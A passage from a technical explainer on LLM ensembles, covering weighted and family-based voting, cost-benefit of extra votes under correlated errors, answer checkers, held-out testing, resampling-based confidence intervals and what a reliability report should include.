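| Large families partly down-weighted | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Best model from each family only | 86.63% | 85.13% | 64.02% |

Giving each model family one vote did worse than the ordinary weighted vote on two of the three datasets. On VQAv2, the best model was right but outvoted on 2.5% of the questions, and family voting corrected about a quarter of these. But it also gave weak families more influence and so lost 1.5 points on the 47.7% of questions where the ordinary vote was already doing well, which nearly cancelled the gain.

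A milder correction divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, and raises the weight of families that have a strong member. Five equal models from one family then count as about 2.6 votes. This beat the weighted vote on all three sets, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. In the last row, eight models did as well as 17 on GQA and nearly as well on VQAv2, with less than half the calls, which is a more useful result for someone on a budget.

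### Weights without an answer key

Weights can also correct for differences in accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best weight for a member with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options is ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)), if members err independently given the right answer and the options are in random order. With two options, a member that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so two of the weaker members cannot outvote the stronger one.

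Ai and colleagues also estimate the accuracies without an answer key, from how often the models agree. With two options, independent models with accuracies *x* and *y* agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Three models give three equations, which are enough to solve for the three accuracies if every model is better than chance. With four strong models, a vote weighted using these estimates beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three data sets. On MMLU, though, the weighted vote scored 90.37%, below the best model's 91.02%. As in Meta's system, shared mistakes make the models look more accurate than they are, so it is useful to check the weights on a small labelled sample.

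### How many votes to buy

With error correlation *r*, going from *m* to *m* + 1 votes adds this many effective votes:

(1 − *r*)/((1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)(1 + *mr*))

| Vote added | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 3rd | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 5th | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 9th | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 17th | 0.14 | 0.01 |

To set the gain against the cost, the builder needs the error rate of the vote. The beta model that fitted the nine judges gives the following figures for yes-or-no questions and members with a 20% error rate:

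| Votes | Vote error if *r* = 0.1 | Extra calls per error avoided | Vote error if *r* = 0.4 | Extra calls per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | – | 20.0% | – |
| 3 | 12.9% | 28 | 17.5% | 81 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 64 | 16.7% | 234 |
| 9 | 7.0% | 142 | 16.0% | 580 |

If a call costs 1 cent and a wrong answer costs 2 euros, avoiding one error is worth the cost of 200 calls. Nine votes are then still worth their cost at a correlation of 0.1, but at 0.4 it isn't worth using more than three.

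To choose the number of votes, Yu and colleagues measure the correlation in a pilot with four samples per question, then stop where another vote would add less than 0.025 effective votes. For Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school mathematics, the correlation was 0.60 and the rule gave six votes, which scored 81.6%, compared with 81.9% for 32. Across five combinations of model and test, accuracy with the chosen number of votes was between 96% and 103% of the accuracy with 32. The cut-off does not account for the cost of calls and errors. At a correlation of 0.4, the rule gives 11 votes, far more than the three worth paying for in the example above.

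### When a checker is a better use of the money

A checker can select a right answer that only a minority of samples give, which a vote cannot do. In the example where 80% of questions are easier and 20% are harder, a vote of nine samples is wrong on 19.7% of all questions. But at least one of the nine is right on 86.6% of the harder questions and practically always on the easier ones, so a perfect checker would reduce the error rate to 2.7% with the same samples.

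Real checkers accept some wrong answers. Suppose a model is right with probability *q* on each attempt, and the system keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer. If the checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones, the returned answer is right with probability *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*). If *q* is 20%, that probability is 83% when the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and 50% when it accepts 25%.

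Unit tests for code can have a low *f* if they cover the cases that matter. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. Another language model is a riskier checker, because it may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

Before adding a checker, the builder can compare the vote's accuracy with the share of questions on which at least one sample is right. In AIMO 3, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while votes over eight attempts averaged 39.3 correct. Part of this gap comes from the extra attempts, so a checker working with eight attempts would gain fewer than six problems. The comparison is misleading on multiple-choice questions, as in the test on Colombian law.

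### Testing the finished ensemble

The final test needs questions that were not used to choose the models, prompts, weights or number of votes. One of Nitarach's prompts, which told the model to write code first, solved 41 problems in its first run, more than any other variant. It solved only 38 and 34 in two further runs.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) measures this effect in a search for the mixture of eleven models whose citations overlap least. On the prompts used to choose the weights, the best mixture had 52.4% of the excess overlap of an average single model. When the weights were chosen on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, it had 54.6%. This bias of 2.2 points is small, but it is larger than most of the gains from clever selection described above.

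Confidence intervals for the error rate, like those for the error correlation, have to be computed by resampling whole questions. Suppose a builder tests the model from the 80/20 example on 200 questions with 50 samples each. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.8 points for the error rate of a single sample. Resampling questions gives about ±3.9 points, because 50 answers to one question give little information about other questions. If several questions come from the same document or customer, the software should resample whole documents or customers.

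To compare the ensemble with its best member, the builder should test both on the same questions and look at those where the results differ. In the three-model example, the ensemble with model D corrects 30 of A's mistakes and adds 15 new ones, a net gain of 1.5 points with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8. If the builder treated the two results as coming from separate tests, the interval would be −1.0 to 4.0, which doesn't rule out zero gain.

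### How many questions a claim of reliability needs

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent question, the probability that it answers *n* questions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. The limit is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.0. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent questions without a failure. Running 300 questions 100 times each isn't enough, because repeated runs of the same question aren't independent.

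A system that only just meets the claim will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of answering 30,000 questions without a failure. To have a 74% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of one in 100,000. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need about 47,000 questions. A builder who repairs the system after a failure has to restart the test with new questions.

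The answer key has to be equally reliable. If one in 1,000 of its answers is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 questions. Someone then has to check every apparent failure by hand, as well as a sample of the apparent successes, since an error in the key can also make a wrong answer look correct.

### What logs with missing votes can show

Many published logs record whether each response was right but not the answer itself. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show that the same log can therefore be consistent with very different accuracies for a vote. Suppose 8 of 20 stored responses to a question are right, and a vote uses nine of the 20 at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

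These two arrangements are the extremes, so they give exact limits on the accuracy of the vote. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the limits for votes of nine were 16 to 33 points apart for four model configurations. Recording the number of invalid responses and the number of options for each question narrowed the gap to between 8 and 14 points. If the log contains the count of every answer, Gui and colleagues can calculate the average over all possible votes of a given size exactly, without simulation.

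Incomplete logs are rarely enough to tell whether more votes are worthwhile. In 17 of 18 sets of stored responses, the possible range of the average gain from using 17 votes instead of 9 included zero. The full logs showed gains of only 0.2 to 0.6 points on SuperGPQA.

Some studies, including one by Yu and colleagues, avoid the problem by counting a vote as right only if more than half of the responses are right. This understates accuracy when the wrong responses are split among different answers, by a median of 5.8 points in the data that Gui and colleagues examined.

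The method of extracting answers can matter more than the number of votes. A rule that kept only the last boxed expression found no usable answer in 36.5% of one set of mathematics responses, and the vote's accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.4%.

### When the kind of question changes

In the pilots by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.53 on grade-school mathematics, 0.61 on questions that combine several documents and 0.79 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The effective number of votes therefore cannot exceed 1.9 on the mathematics or 1.3 on the yes-or-no questions.

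The best members can also change with the question set. One of Bugaud's models, fine-tuned on VQAv2, ranked third of 17 on that set but fourteenth on TextVQA. Bugaud's results for family voting also depended on the questions, because two families that were weak on VQAv2 did worse on TextVQA, where they were right less than half of the time.

If only the proportions of known kinds of question change, the builder can recalculate the overall error rate from the rate for each kind. In the 80/20 example, a vote of nine is wrong on 0.1% of easier questions and 98% of harder ones, so its error rate would rise from 19.7% to 49% if half of the questions were harder. A new kind of question has no measured error rate, so the builder needs to run a new test. The builder also needs a new test after a provider updates one of the models.

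### What a report of reliability should contain

A report on an ensemble should give enough detail for a reader to rebuild it. This includes the exact model versions, prompts, sampling settings and weights, and the rules for extracting answers, breaking ties and handling invalid responses. The report should also say where the test questions came from, how many independent sources they represent, how many configurations the builder tried and whether any test questions influenced the choice among them.

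The results should include the number of questions and failures, with an interval from resampling questions, and separate figures for each important kind of question. They should also include the best single member's results, both with one answer and with the ensemble's whole budget. The share of questions that every member got wrong shows how much a better way of choosing among their answers could improve the result. Publishing the count of each answer to each question lets others test different numbers of votes. For the team of models A, B and D, the main result would be that the team was wrong on 85 of 1,000 new questions, with a 95% interval of 6.8% to 10.2%, compared with 100 for model A alone. The result for three samples from A should appear with it, even if the three samples did better than the team.
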